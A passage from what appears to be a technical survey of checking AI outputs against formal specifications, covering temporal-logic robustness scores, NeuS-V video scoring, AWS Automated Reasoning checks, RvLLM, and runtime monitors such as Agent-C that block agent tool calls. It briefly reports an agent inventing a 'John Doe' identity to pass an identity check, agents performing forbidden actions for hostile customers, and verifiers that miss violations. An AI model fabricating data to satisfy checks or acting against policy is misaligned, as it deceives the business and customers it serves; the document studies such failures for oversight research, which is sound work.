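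**Scaling.** Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing each margin by known operating bounds. Someone has to know the bounds for each quantity. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example with a vehicle's speed and engine revolutions. Dividing a speed margin of 45 by 2,100, a figure from the range for revolutions, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near violation even though the speed was far from its limit.

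Even with separate bounds, the choice of scale is a judgement. The Paris example divided each margin by its limit, but the customer might care more about what is likely to go wrong. If prices rarely rise by more than $20 after booking and three-hour delays are common, the scaled margins are 50/20 = 2.5 for price and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 for the deadline, so the deadline is again the tighter constraint. This scale is closer to the original idea of robustness as tolerance to disturbance, but it requires data on disturbances.

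Scaling also makes yes-or-no facts comparable with numeric margins. Donzé and Maler represent true and false as +1 and −1. Next to raw margins of 50 dollars and 2 hours, a successful identity check would count as 1 and look like the weakest part of the session because its margin is the smallest. If all the other margins lie between −1 and 1, a successful check never lowers the score, and a failed one always sets it to −1.

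**Squashing.** *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) passes each margin through tanh, which compresses it into the range from −1 to 1. A signal that stays between −3 and 3 can't reach a threshold of 10 or 10 million, and squashing puts both margins close to −1. This limits extreme values but doesn't make margins in different units comparable. Squashing preserves order, so a margin of 2 hours is still smaller than a margin of 50 dollars. It also makes the $50 and $350 margins nearly identical.

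**Weights.** *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) attaches weights to the parts of a formula, to express the importance of obligatory parts and the priority of alternatives. In the version that *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses to learn from people's preferences, "φ and ψ" has the value

min(*w*₁ × value of φ, *w*₂ × value of ψ).

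Dividing the two parts by 800 dollars and 24 hours is the same as giving them weights of 1/800 and 1/24, so choosing the units also sets the weights. A weighted minimum is negative whenever either part is negative, whereas a weighted sum can let a success on one part offset a failure on the other.

A minimum depends only on the worst part, so improving any other part leaves the score unchanged. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) replaces the minimum with averages chosen to keep the sign correct. If two margins *x* and *y* are both positive, the score for "and" is √((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)) − 1. If either is negative or zero, any positive margin counts as zero and the score is the ordinary average.

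With the budget's margin at 0.0625, raising the deadline's margin from 0.083 to 0.5 leaves the minimum at 0.0625 but raises this score from 0.07 to 0.26. However, the size of a violation becomes hard to interpret. The score is −0.1 if one of ten requirements fails completely, at −1, and the rest pass, but also if all ten fail by 0.1. The method also needs signals with known bounds, because it first scales them to between −1 and 1.

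**Smoothing.** Some optimisation methods need a score that changes smoothly, and scores built from minimums and maximums don't. A common substitute for the maximum of *a* and *b* is (1/β) ln(e^(β*a*) + e^(β*b*)), which gets closer to the true maximum as β grows. Suppose a formula allows either of two alternatives and both fail by 0.1. The smooth value is about +0.59 with β = 1, which wrongly indicates a pass, and about −0.03 with β = 10, which correctly indicates a failure. Mehdipour and colleagues note that with such approximations, a positive score guarantees compliance only if it exceeds some threshold.

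The best compromise depends on how the score will be used. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares measures on whether the score has the right sign, is smooth and rises with partial progress. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) assesses them as rewards for learning.

None of these remedies turns a margin into a probability of success. Having $50 left is plenty if the trip is fully booked, but it may be too little if the customer still needs a train from the airport. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) argues that robustness should rise with the probability of satisfying a statement, which requires a model of how the system will behave next. Vehicle physics can supply much of that model for traffic rules, but a refund desk would have to estimate it from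 past sessions.

### Probability of satisfaction in NeuS-V

For some outputs, the main uncertainty is about what the output contains. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, present NeuS-V, which estimates the probability that a generated video satisfies its prompt. It works in five steps:

1. Language models turn the prompt into propositions and temporal formulas. There is a formula for each aspect the tool scores: which objects appear, where they are, what they do, and whether the video as a whole follows the prompt.
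2. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, answers yes or no to whether each proposition holds in each group of three frames. The probability it assigns to its answer becomes a confidence, which the researchers calibrated on 40,000 matched and mismatched pairs of images and captions.
3. A program builds a probabilistic automaton. Its states are the possible combinations of true and false propositions for each group of frames.
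4. A model checker called STORM computes the probability that a path through the automaton satisfies the formula.
5. The tool compares this probability with those of a large sample of other generated videos, converts it to a rank between 0 and 1, and averages the ranks for the four aspects.

In the researchers' example, a cyclist turns to avoid an obstacle. For one group of frames, the confidence that the cyclist turns is 0.8, and the confidence that the cyclist avoids the obstacle is 0.9. The automaton gives the state in which both are true a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The state in which only the turn is true gets 0.08, the state in which only the avoidance is true gets 0.18, and the state in which neither is true gets 0.02.

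Multiplying treats the two facts as independent, although a cyclist who turns is more likely to avoid the obstacle. The automaton treats successive groups of frames as independent too, so the result depends on the length of the video. If a proposition has a confidence of 0.9 in each of 20 groups, "always" gets a probability of only 12%. If it has a confidence of 0.1 in each, "eventually" gets 88%. Calibration helps only to the extent that it moves doubtful confidences towards 0 or 1.

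A final score of 0.7 means that the video ranks, on average, above about 70% of the sample, not that it has a 70% chance of matching its prompt. The same video would score lower if the sample contained better videos. Because the score averages four ranks, a video with the right objects in the wrong order can still score fairly well. Sharan and colleagues add that the tool doesn't penalise a video for containing things the prompt never asked for.

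To test the score, 20 annotators rated how well 640 videos matched their prompts, with instructions to disregard visual quality. The videos came from four models and 160 prompts.

| Video model | Average NeuS-V score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 0.723 | 0.48 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.589 | 0.54 |
| T2V-Turbo-v2 | 0.552 | 0.55 |
| Pika | 0.508 | 0.62 |

Sharan and colleagues report a correlation with human ratings more than five times that of existing metrics. With coefficients of this size, the earlier metrics must have correlated at around 0.1, so they barely tracked the ratings. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the main comparison was with VBench, which focuses on visual quality, and the annotators had been told to ignore visual quality.

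A better test of the logic replaces the formulas with a list of yes-or-no questions about the prompt, which a vision-language model answers frame by frame or for the whole video. The resulting scores also correlated with the ratings, but less strongly than NeuS-V's. However, this test used different vision-language models from the main experiment, and the choice of model has a large effect. When NeuS-V used LLaMA 3.2, looking at one frame at a time, instead of InternVL2, its correlations fell from between 0.29 and 0.51 to between −0.02 and 0.16. Some of NeuS-V's advantage over the question lists may therefore come from better grounding rather than temporal logic.

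The evidence is thinnest for prompts with three temporal or logical operators, where temporal logic should matter most. On these prompts, the correlation was 0.78 for CogVideoX-5B but −0.01 for Gen-3. Each figure is based on only 20 videos, so the true correlation for Gen-3 could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45. In another test, on real videos, NeuS-V gave matching captions an average score of 0.82 and mismatched ones 0.30, a wider gap than VBench's 0.78 and 0.40. But a caption from a different video usually describes different objects, so a tool can reject it without considering the order of events.

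Newer video models have replaced all four, so the average scores are now only of historical interest. The correlations also need remeasuring, since newer models may make subtler mistakes. *We'll Fix it in Post* (Choi, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) later used the method to find the weak point of a video. Its tool sets the confidence of each proposition to 1 in turn and identifies which change raises the probability of satisfaction most. If making "the person is standing" certain raises it most, the tool regenerates that part of the video.

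The tool repeats this until the NeuS-V score passes 0.7 or the number of rounds equals the number of propositions. Choi and colleagues report that it improves alignment with prompts by almost 40%, again measured by the NeuS-V score. Some of that gain is built in, because the tool revises a video until its score is high. A video that scores higher only because the vision-language model made a mistake would also count as an improvement.

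### Testing a score against human judgement

A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how someone will use the score. One use is picking the better of two videos. If scores and ratings both followed a normal distribution, correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 would mean that the score and the annotators agreed on 66% to 71% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This may be enough to compare two models over hundreds of videos, since individual errors partly average out, but it is weak support for accepting or rejecting a single video.

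When a score is used to accept or reject outputs, the relevant figures are how many bad outputs score above the threshold and how many good ones score below it. A correlation with human ratings can hide the number of bad outputs above the threshold. Suppose the agent paid a stranger in five of 1,000 refund sessions. A score that ignores identity but otherwise matches the managers' ratings exactly would agree with them on 995 sessions, and its correlation could still be high.

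The shop can test for this by adding faults to correct sessions, as Mohammadi did to test judges. Each copy of a session would get one fault, such as a skipped identity check, a late reply or a missing greeting. Managers who haven't seen the scores would say which of two faulty copies is worse, and the shop would count how often the scores rank the two copies the same way. The share of requirements met fails this test, because with ten requirements every fault lowers it by 0.1.

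A second manager's judgements of the same pairs provide a benchmark for the score. If the two managers agree on only 80% of pairs, a score that agrees with one of them on 78% is doing about as well as the other manager. As with labelled runs, disagreement may mean that the policy is unsettled, in which case any weights would be arbitrary. If the shop uses some of the judgements to choose its weights, scales or threshold, it has to test the result on others, since almost any score with enough adjustable numbers will fit the sessions used to set them.

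## Checking chatbot answers against a written policy

A chatbot that only answers questions can still promise a refund that the shop's policy rules out. To check its answer, a program has to work out whether the answer follows from the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has sold a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explain how it works and report its test results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

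The service's logic has no operators for time, so it is better suited to questions such as who qualifies for a refund than to rules about the order of an agent's actions. AWS has a newer service for agents, Greenlight, which Faye (2026) describes in *AWS executives* as proving that policies hold for an agent's business rules and tools.

### From a document to variables and rules

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy:

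- Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a flat $10 processing fee.
- Credits can pay for up to half of the final admission, at $1 per credit. They cost $0.60 each and come in fives. Visitors who use credits get a discount of at most 25%.
- A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense.

The service splits a document into passages. In each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The variable *isLowSeason*, for example, is true if the day of the visit falls in the low season, and one rule that uses it is

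*isLowSeason* → *admissionFee* = 0.75 × *baseFee*.

If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. A program then combines the passages, merging variables that are close in meaning and renaming any that share a name but mean different things. A 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Each variable also has an English description, which a model later uses to match a customer's words to the variable. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of *tenureMonths* is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not translate "2 years" correctly. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months.

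### Vetting the rules

Experts can vet the rules before anyone relies on them. They can run a *linter*, a program that flags suspicious patterns such as unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules with no connection to each other. They can also inspect the rules one by one, in SMT-LIB or in structured English. The English comes from fixed templates, so no language model can distort it.

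The third way is testing. An expert can write a question and answer, along with the verdict they expect. If the service returns a different verdict, either the rules or the translation of the test could be wrong. A solver can also generate tests from the rules, each with the verdict the rules imply. These tests need no translation, so if an expert disagrees with the verdict, the rules are wrong.

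An and colleagues vetted the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The service had turned this into two rules:

- *flight operated* ∧ ¬*travelled* → ¬*refundable*
- *denied boarding* → *refundable*

Like the conflict over refunds during stocktaking, this one appears only in a case that triggers both rules. Here, that case was a test about a passenger whom the airline had turned away from a flight that operated. The expert then has to add the exception to the first rule. Other problems were in the policy itself. For instance, it offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

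In June 2026, AWS automated some of this work. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the service can now work out how to change a policy so that it passes its tests, and rewrite variable descriptions that cause ambiguous translations. Teams that use this should hold back some tests to check the revised policy.

### Translating each answer three times

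When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into *premises*, the facts taken as given, and *claims*, the statements to check. Suppose a visitor writes that they are a senior, want to come in the low season and have $35.40, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. The premises are the visitor's age class, the season and the $35.40. The claim is that the park will not admit them.

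To guard against mistakes at this step, three models each translate the exchange. For every pair of premises P and claim C, a solver calculates

confidence = translations that imply "if P, then C" / all translations.

A translation doesn't count if it contradicts P, since it would then imply "if P, then C" vacuously. It can be more general than the pair, so a draft that left out the season and refused anyone with $35.40 would still support the claim about low-season visitors. If two models conclude that the park refuses the visitor and one concludes that it admits them, the two readings have confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default the service requires 3/3, so it would report the exchange as ambiguous. The whole check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

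### What the verdicts mean

The solver then checks each claim against the policy and marks it valid if it is true in every case where the policy and the premises are true. The table shows the main verdicts for a policy with two rules: full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave, and length of service is never negative.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
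| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the premises | Full-time, 18 months: "You're eligible" |
| Invalid | The opposite of the claim follows | Full-time, 18 months: "You're not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | Neither the claim nor its opposite follows | Full-time, service not stated: "You're eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | Full-time, −3 months: any answer |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?", with no clue who "they" are |

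When an answer contains several claims, the service gives it the worst of their verdicts. The service only reports its findings, and the company's own software determines how to handle them.

The leave rule works in one direction, like the one-way specification that Lahiri tested. If an employee has three months' service, the rule doesn't apply, so "You're eligible" is satisfiable. The policy needs another rule, that nobody else is eligible, to produce the "invalid" result most people would expect. AWS recommends if-then rules, so an expert who vets a policy should check whether each "if" in the document means "only if".

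A valid verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return a valid verdict. It will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but someone has to read the list to notice the problem.

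### The senior with $35.40

Whether $35.40 is enough depends on how the visitor pays:

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash plus the cost of credits | $32.50 | $23.125 + $9 = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.34** |

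The visitor can use at most 15 credits, because half of $38.125 is about $19 and credits come in fives. With 10 credits, the total would be $37.54. So the answer "not enough" is right for someone who pays only in cash and wrong for someone who buys 15 credits. The service classifies the answer as satisfiable and returns one scenario where it is right and one where it is wrong. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, classified the answer as valid. Both mentioned the credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without calculating the price.

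A person might go further and call the answer invalid, since the visitor asked whether they *can* get in and there is a way to. The service's logic has no quantifiers, so it can't directly express "there is some number of credits that makes this affordable". Instead, it treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor.

The verdict also depends on what "final expense" means in the policy. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends, $32.125. If the phrase meant the admission fee of $38.125, the tax would be $3.81 instead of $3.21 and the total would be $35.94. Then no route would cost $35.40 or less, and the chatbot's answer would be valid. The printed feedback also uses "final admission fee" inconsistently, giving it as $38.125 before tax in one scenario and $35.75 after tax in the other.

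### Wrong approvals and missed answers

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these answers, 377 were correct, and the researchers made most of the other 186 by editing correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They checked every answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policies that no expert had vetted. The table compares three settings of the service with a single model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 using extended thinking.

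| Method | Correct answers approved (recall) | Wrong answers approved | Precision | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, 3 of 3 translations agree | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Service, 2 of 3 agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| Service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Model judge | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

"Soundness" has an unusual meaning here. It is

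1 − wrong approvals / all decisions,

which for the strictest setting is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, and report recall alongside it for that reason. They set a target of 99%, and the only other method to reach it was LINC, an earlier research system that approved 6.6% of the correct answers and failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases.

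The service has a much smaller advantage in precision, the share of approvals that are right. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 of the judge's. Randomly discarding 73% of the judge's approvals would leave about 169 correct and 13 wrong, for a soundness of 99.2%, which also meets the target. The service made 10 wrong approvals, and the difference between 10 and 13 could easily be chance, particularly since one bad case can count three times.

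Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. A third of the answers in this test were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, and the judge had still approved 8.8% of the wrong ones, its soundness would have been 99.6% without discarding anything.

Requiring translations to agree removes wrong approvals only somewhat better than discarding approvals at random. When all three had to agree, wrong approvals fell from 27 to 10 and correct ones from 317 to 169. Discarding approvals at random until 169 correct ones remained would have left about 14 wrong ones. The models probably share some misreadings, as Kohli's judges did, and comparing their translations can't reveal those.

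AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and still advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The 99% in An and colleagues' results is soundness, not accuracy. In this test, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of correct responses. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. A well-vetted policy and simpler questions could give much better figures.

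### When low recall is acceptable

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that approving a wrong answer does more harm than failing to approve a correct one. A company whose chatbot wrongly tells customers they qualify for 0% interest does real harm at scale, whereas a correct answer that the service fails to approve can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a member of staff. They prefer soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval.

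In the test, the strictest setting made 39 fewer wrong approvals than the judge but held back 453 more correct answers. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval does more harm than about 12 unnecessary referrals. That is probably true of a wrongly promised $140 refund, if a referral takes a clerk two minutes, but probably not of a wrong answer about gift wrapping. A company that thinks the trade worthwhile should still compare the service with a judge that approves only the answers it is most confident about, which would be a stronger baseline than a judge that discards approvals at random.

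The service has other advantages that the table doesn't measure. It lists the rules behind each valid or invalid verdict, so an auditor can check the reasoning and an expert can fix a bad rule once for all later answers. In the Ryanair study, several hours of vetting raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers, a true rate of wrong approvals as high as 15% could still produce none, and only about a third of the tests were new to the people who did the vetting. Even so, vetting is the only change in these experiments that improved both figures.

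The mistakes in edited answers may also differ from those chatbots make, as An and colleagues point out. Their edited collection is not public, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

### Rules written by experts

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, have experts write the rules from the start. Their system, RvLLM, uses a simple if-then language in which every basic statement has an English description. A Singapore regulation against chewing gum on the railway becomes

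*InRailway*(x) → ¬*ChewGum*(x).

In one test story, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. A language model reads the story and marks both people as being on the railway and Alex as chewing gum. It marks whether the stranger is chewing gum as "unknown" because the story doesn't make this clear. A program then applies the rule, concludes that Alex should not be chewing gum, and reports the contradiction.

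RvLLM can also use a rule to generate a follow-up question for the chatbot. If the chatbot answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, the rules of arithmetic imply that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the chatbot about the second comparison, and an answer of "no" contradicts the first answer.

A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 railway regulations. The researchers tried 13 models on 304 stories, 280 of which contained a violation. Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations detected from 57.7% to 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 78.3% to 94.0% for DeepSeek-V3, both since superseded. A story counted as flagged if either the model or RvLLM flagged it, so adding RvLLM could not lower the rate of detection or of false alarms. False alarms rose for six models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they rose from none to 17.4% of the safe stories, but there were only 24 safe stories,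 so each one changes the rate by about four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the model that reads the text.

Expert rules avoid errors in translating the policy, but they cover only what the expert wrote down. Zhang and colleagues wrote three specifications for inequality problems from school examinations, each covering one common kind of mistake. One small model got 23 problems wrong. Fifteen of its errors were of these three kinds, and RvLLM caught 12 of those 15, or 52% of all 23 errors.

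*PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the work of compliance reviews in the same way, using a language model to extract the facts and the solver Z3 to apply the rule. Its F1 score on non-compliant cases was 30.8 points higher than the best prompting method's. Clearer rules may account for part of this gain, since adding a tightened version of the rule to the raw policy raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% when a model made the final decision itself.

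### Training models to write for a solver

Both AWS's service and RvLLM depend on how well a model translates text into logic, and several groups trained models for that step in 2026. Sun and Meel (2026) used reinforcement learning in *SAT-RL* to teach models to work with solvers over several turns. They report substantial gains on logic tasks, both those similar to the training material and those different from it.

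In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model solve problems by writing SMT-LIB programs, running them in Z3 and repairing them. They then trained smaller models on the attempts that reached the right answer with a nontrivial program that ran and used the facts of the problem. Across 37 benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The second gain matters more for a service that has to answer the same question many times. Accuracy improved least for the largest model, which already scored 99.1%. These problems have known answers, but a shop's policy usually has no reference translation.

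In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at AWS, instead used agreement between translations to build training data. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each text ten times, and the researchers grouped equivalent translations. If one group was clearly the largest, they used a translation from it. If the vote was closer, a model chose between the two largest groups. If the translations were widely scattered, the researchers combined the top two or dropped the text. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data matched the reference formula on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6%. It also took about 4 seconds per translation, compared with 17 for Claude, which would help a service that translates everything three times.

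Agreement among drafts was a weak guide to which translation was right. In a separate comparison, a random draft from the trained model was correct 24.1% of the time, and a draft from the largest group of agreeing drafts was correct 25.9% of the time. At least one of ten drafts was correct 31.5% of the time. One small model wrote all these drafts, and different models may make more varied mistakes.

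The reference formulas can also be wrong. The prompt for these translations contains one worked example, about a woman, Rina, who is "either a student or unaware that caffeine is a drug, but not both". Its formula means that she is both or neither. A model that learned from this example would write the opposite of what the sentence means.

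## Blocking, revising and training on the result of a check

Software that receives a verdict from AWS's service or any other checker can block the output, send it back to the model for revision, or store the verdict as a reward for training. Flaws in the specification matter more for revision than for blocking, and most for training. A monitor that blocks payments applies the formula to one proposed action at a time, whereas training applies it to thousands of outputs and reinforces whatever passes, including outputs that pass only because the formula leaves something out.

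### Blocking a tool call before it runs

Agent-C, the checker that Kamath and colleagues built and tested on the τ-bench policies, examines each tool call before it runs. Developers write ordering rules with words such as *Before* and *After*, and the program translates them into first-order logic. In simplified form, the rule that the agent must verify an order's owner before paying becomes

∀t (pays(t) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ verified_user(t′) = order_owner(t))).

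This means that for every step *t* at which the agent pays, it verified the owner of that order at an earlier step *t*′.

Agent-C blocks only violations that no later step could repair. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the whole specification. If none can, it discards the call. It tests a rule such as "after opening a case, close it" only when the agent tries to finish. If the case is still open then, the session ends with an error, because a monitor can't make the agent perform an action.

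After discarding a call, Agent-C lets the model try again. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the call and make the rejected version less likely. Commercial models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the beginning.

With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in 100% of sessions. The table shows how the same models, since superseded, performed without it, and how many tasks they completed within the policy.

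| Model and tasks | Followed policy, without Agent-C | Completed within policy, without | Completed within policy, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

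The 100% was nearly guaranteed, because Kamath and colleagues judged the sessions against the same policies that Agent-C enforced. It shows that the software works, but doesn't show that the rules capture everything the policy's authors wanted. The last two columns are more informative because they show that blocking did not reduce the number of completed tasks, which it could easily have done. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, compliance rose by 30 points while compliant completion rose by only 1.5, so most of the sessions that used to break a rule now followed the rules but still failed to complete the task.

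Blocking helped most with hostile customers. In 17 retail tasks where the user pursued a forbidden goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it.

A specification used for blocking must also leave the agent a permitted way to finish in every situation. Suppose the refund desk enforces two rules: answer every request by paying or declining, and do neither until the customer's identity is verified. If the customer refuses to identify themselves, the monitor blocks both answers and the session can't end properly. A satisfiability test won't find this problem, because it only checks whether some session can satisfy both rules, and a session with a cooperative customer does. The shop has to add a third answer, such as escalation to a manager, that the agent may give at any time.

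### The safe success rate

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It measures the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent left the database in the right final state and broke no safety rule at any point.

They ran two small open-weight models on τ-bench in three set-ups: with no verifier, with a verifier that had only general instructions, and with one that also had the safety rules. The verifier was not a formal monitor. It was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. In retail, it reportedly intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls, yet the safe success rates were tiny:

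| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding from a single study in the field, and summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate). The table doesn't support that summary, because the rate was just as low without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B it was slightly higher with one. Sessions with a verifier rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with neither, so rejections reduced success only slightly. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without, partly because of an added planning step.

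The survey also suggests that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. A simpler explanation is that the verifier missed most of the violations that mattered. It let a call through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 sessions, and only one of those succeeded. The verifier must therefore have passed nearly all the violations in successful sessions without rejecting them, so the 94.1% can't include them.

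Many of these violations were invented identities. In one retail session without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. A formula that requires only a successful lookup would have accepted it too. Sah and colleagues propose that a program reject any identifier with no source in the session. In the notation used earlier for approvals, this is

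G ∀x (lookup(x) → O supplied(x)),

where *supplied* means that the customer or an earlier tool result provided *x*.

Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They chose this rating because the study has limitations and covers only one simulated domain, and because there is no second study. They also rate the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance "Very Low". The two results don't contradict each other, because Kamath and colleagues used stronger models, a formal monitor that could query the database, and a different definition of a violation. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

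### Returning the violation to the model

A model can learn what was wrong from a counterexample, such as "this refund goes to a PayPal account, but the customer paid by credit card", but not from a bare rejection. The system in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) returns such messages while the model is still working. At intervals, a copy of the model (or a simple parser) reads the work so far and extracts the values that a set of small checking programs need. If a check fails, the system deletes what the model has written since that reading, inserts an explanation and lets the model continue. The model keeps reasoning while the checks run, but a call that changes a record has to wait for the result. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

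They tested it with Qwen3-30B on telephone-company support tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench:

| Checks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the written policy | 42.1% |
| Also from recorded runs | 71.1% |
| Also from each task's prompt | 87.7% |

Most of the improvement came from requirements that the policy didn't state. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The researchers found such gaps by studying runs, with the benchmark's expected results as a guide. A shop has no such results, so its managers would have to say which runs were wrong. Stronger models also gained less. On a set of travel tasks, GPT-5.4 rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

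False alarms matter more when the model acts on them. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which a run switches between compliant and non-compliant states. If a compliant run becomes non-compliant with probability *s* at each step, and a non-compliant run recovers with probability *r*, the run is compliant *r*/(*r* + *s*) of the time in the long run. If both are 10% without feedback, the run is compliant half the time. Suppose a checker catches 80% of violations, its feedback repairs 60% of those, and it never raises a false alarm. Then *r* rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the run is compliant 83% of the time. If the checker still catches 80% of violations but its feedback repairs only 20% of those, and it also wrongly flags half of all compliant steps and makes the run non-compliant in half of those cases, then *r* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.3. The run is then compliant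 38% of the time, less than without feedback.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the checker will wrongly pass a bad output. If a checker wrongly passes 3% of bad outputs and a model submits six bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 17%, assuming independent errors. The high pass rates that FormalJudge's feedback produced may partly reflect such errors.

In video, the useful counterexample is a missing event and when it should have happened. Choi and colleagues' tool finds the weakest proposition, then tests the effect of assuming it is true at each frame in turn. It picks the frame where this most increases the probability that the video satisfies the specification, and keeps the video up to that point. A language model then writes a new prompt for the rest. The improvement of almost 40% mentioned earlier applies to one video model, Pika 2.2, whose average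 score rose from 0.577 to 0.811. The relative gains for CogVideoX-5B and Gen-3 were 26% and 18%.

Comparisons suggest that the diagnosis itself helps. When the researchers had Pika generate the events one by one without the diagnosis, the score reached only 0.612. Pika's average rose from 0.394 to 0.505 on a separate benchmark that doesn't use the tool's own score. In a blind comparison, people preferred the edited video in 52% of trials, were often neutral, and seldom rated it worse.

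### Turning a temporal formula into a reward

Blocking and revising leave the model unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If every session ends, the automaton for a temporal formula can supply the reward directly. The automaton for ¬*refund* W *verified* needs three states: not yet verified, verified, and violated. It starts as not yet verified, moves to verified after an identity check, and moves to violated if a refund comes before the check. When the session ends, the reward is 0 if the automaton is in the violated state and 1 otherwise.

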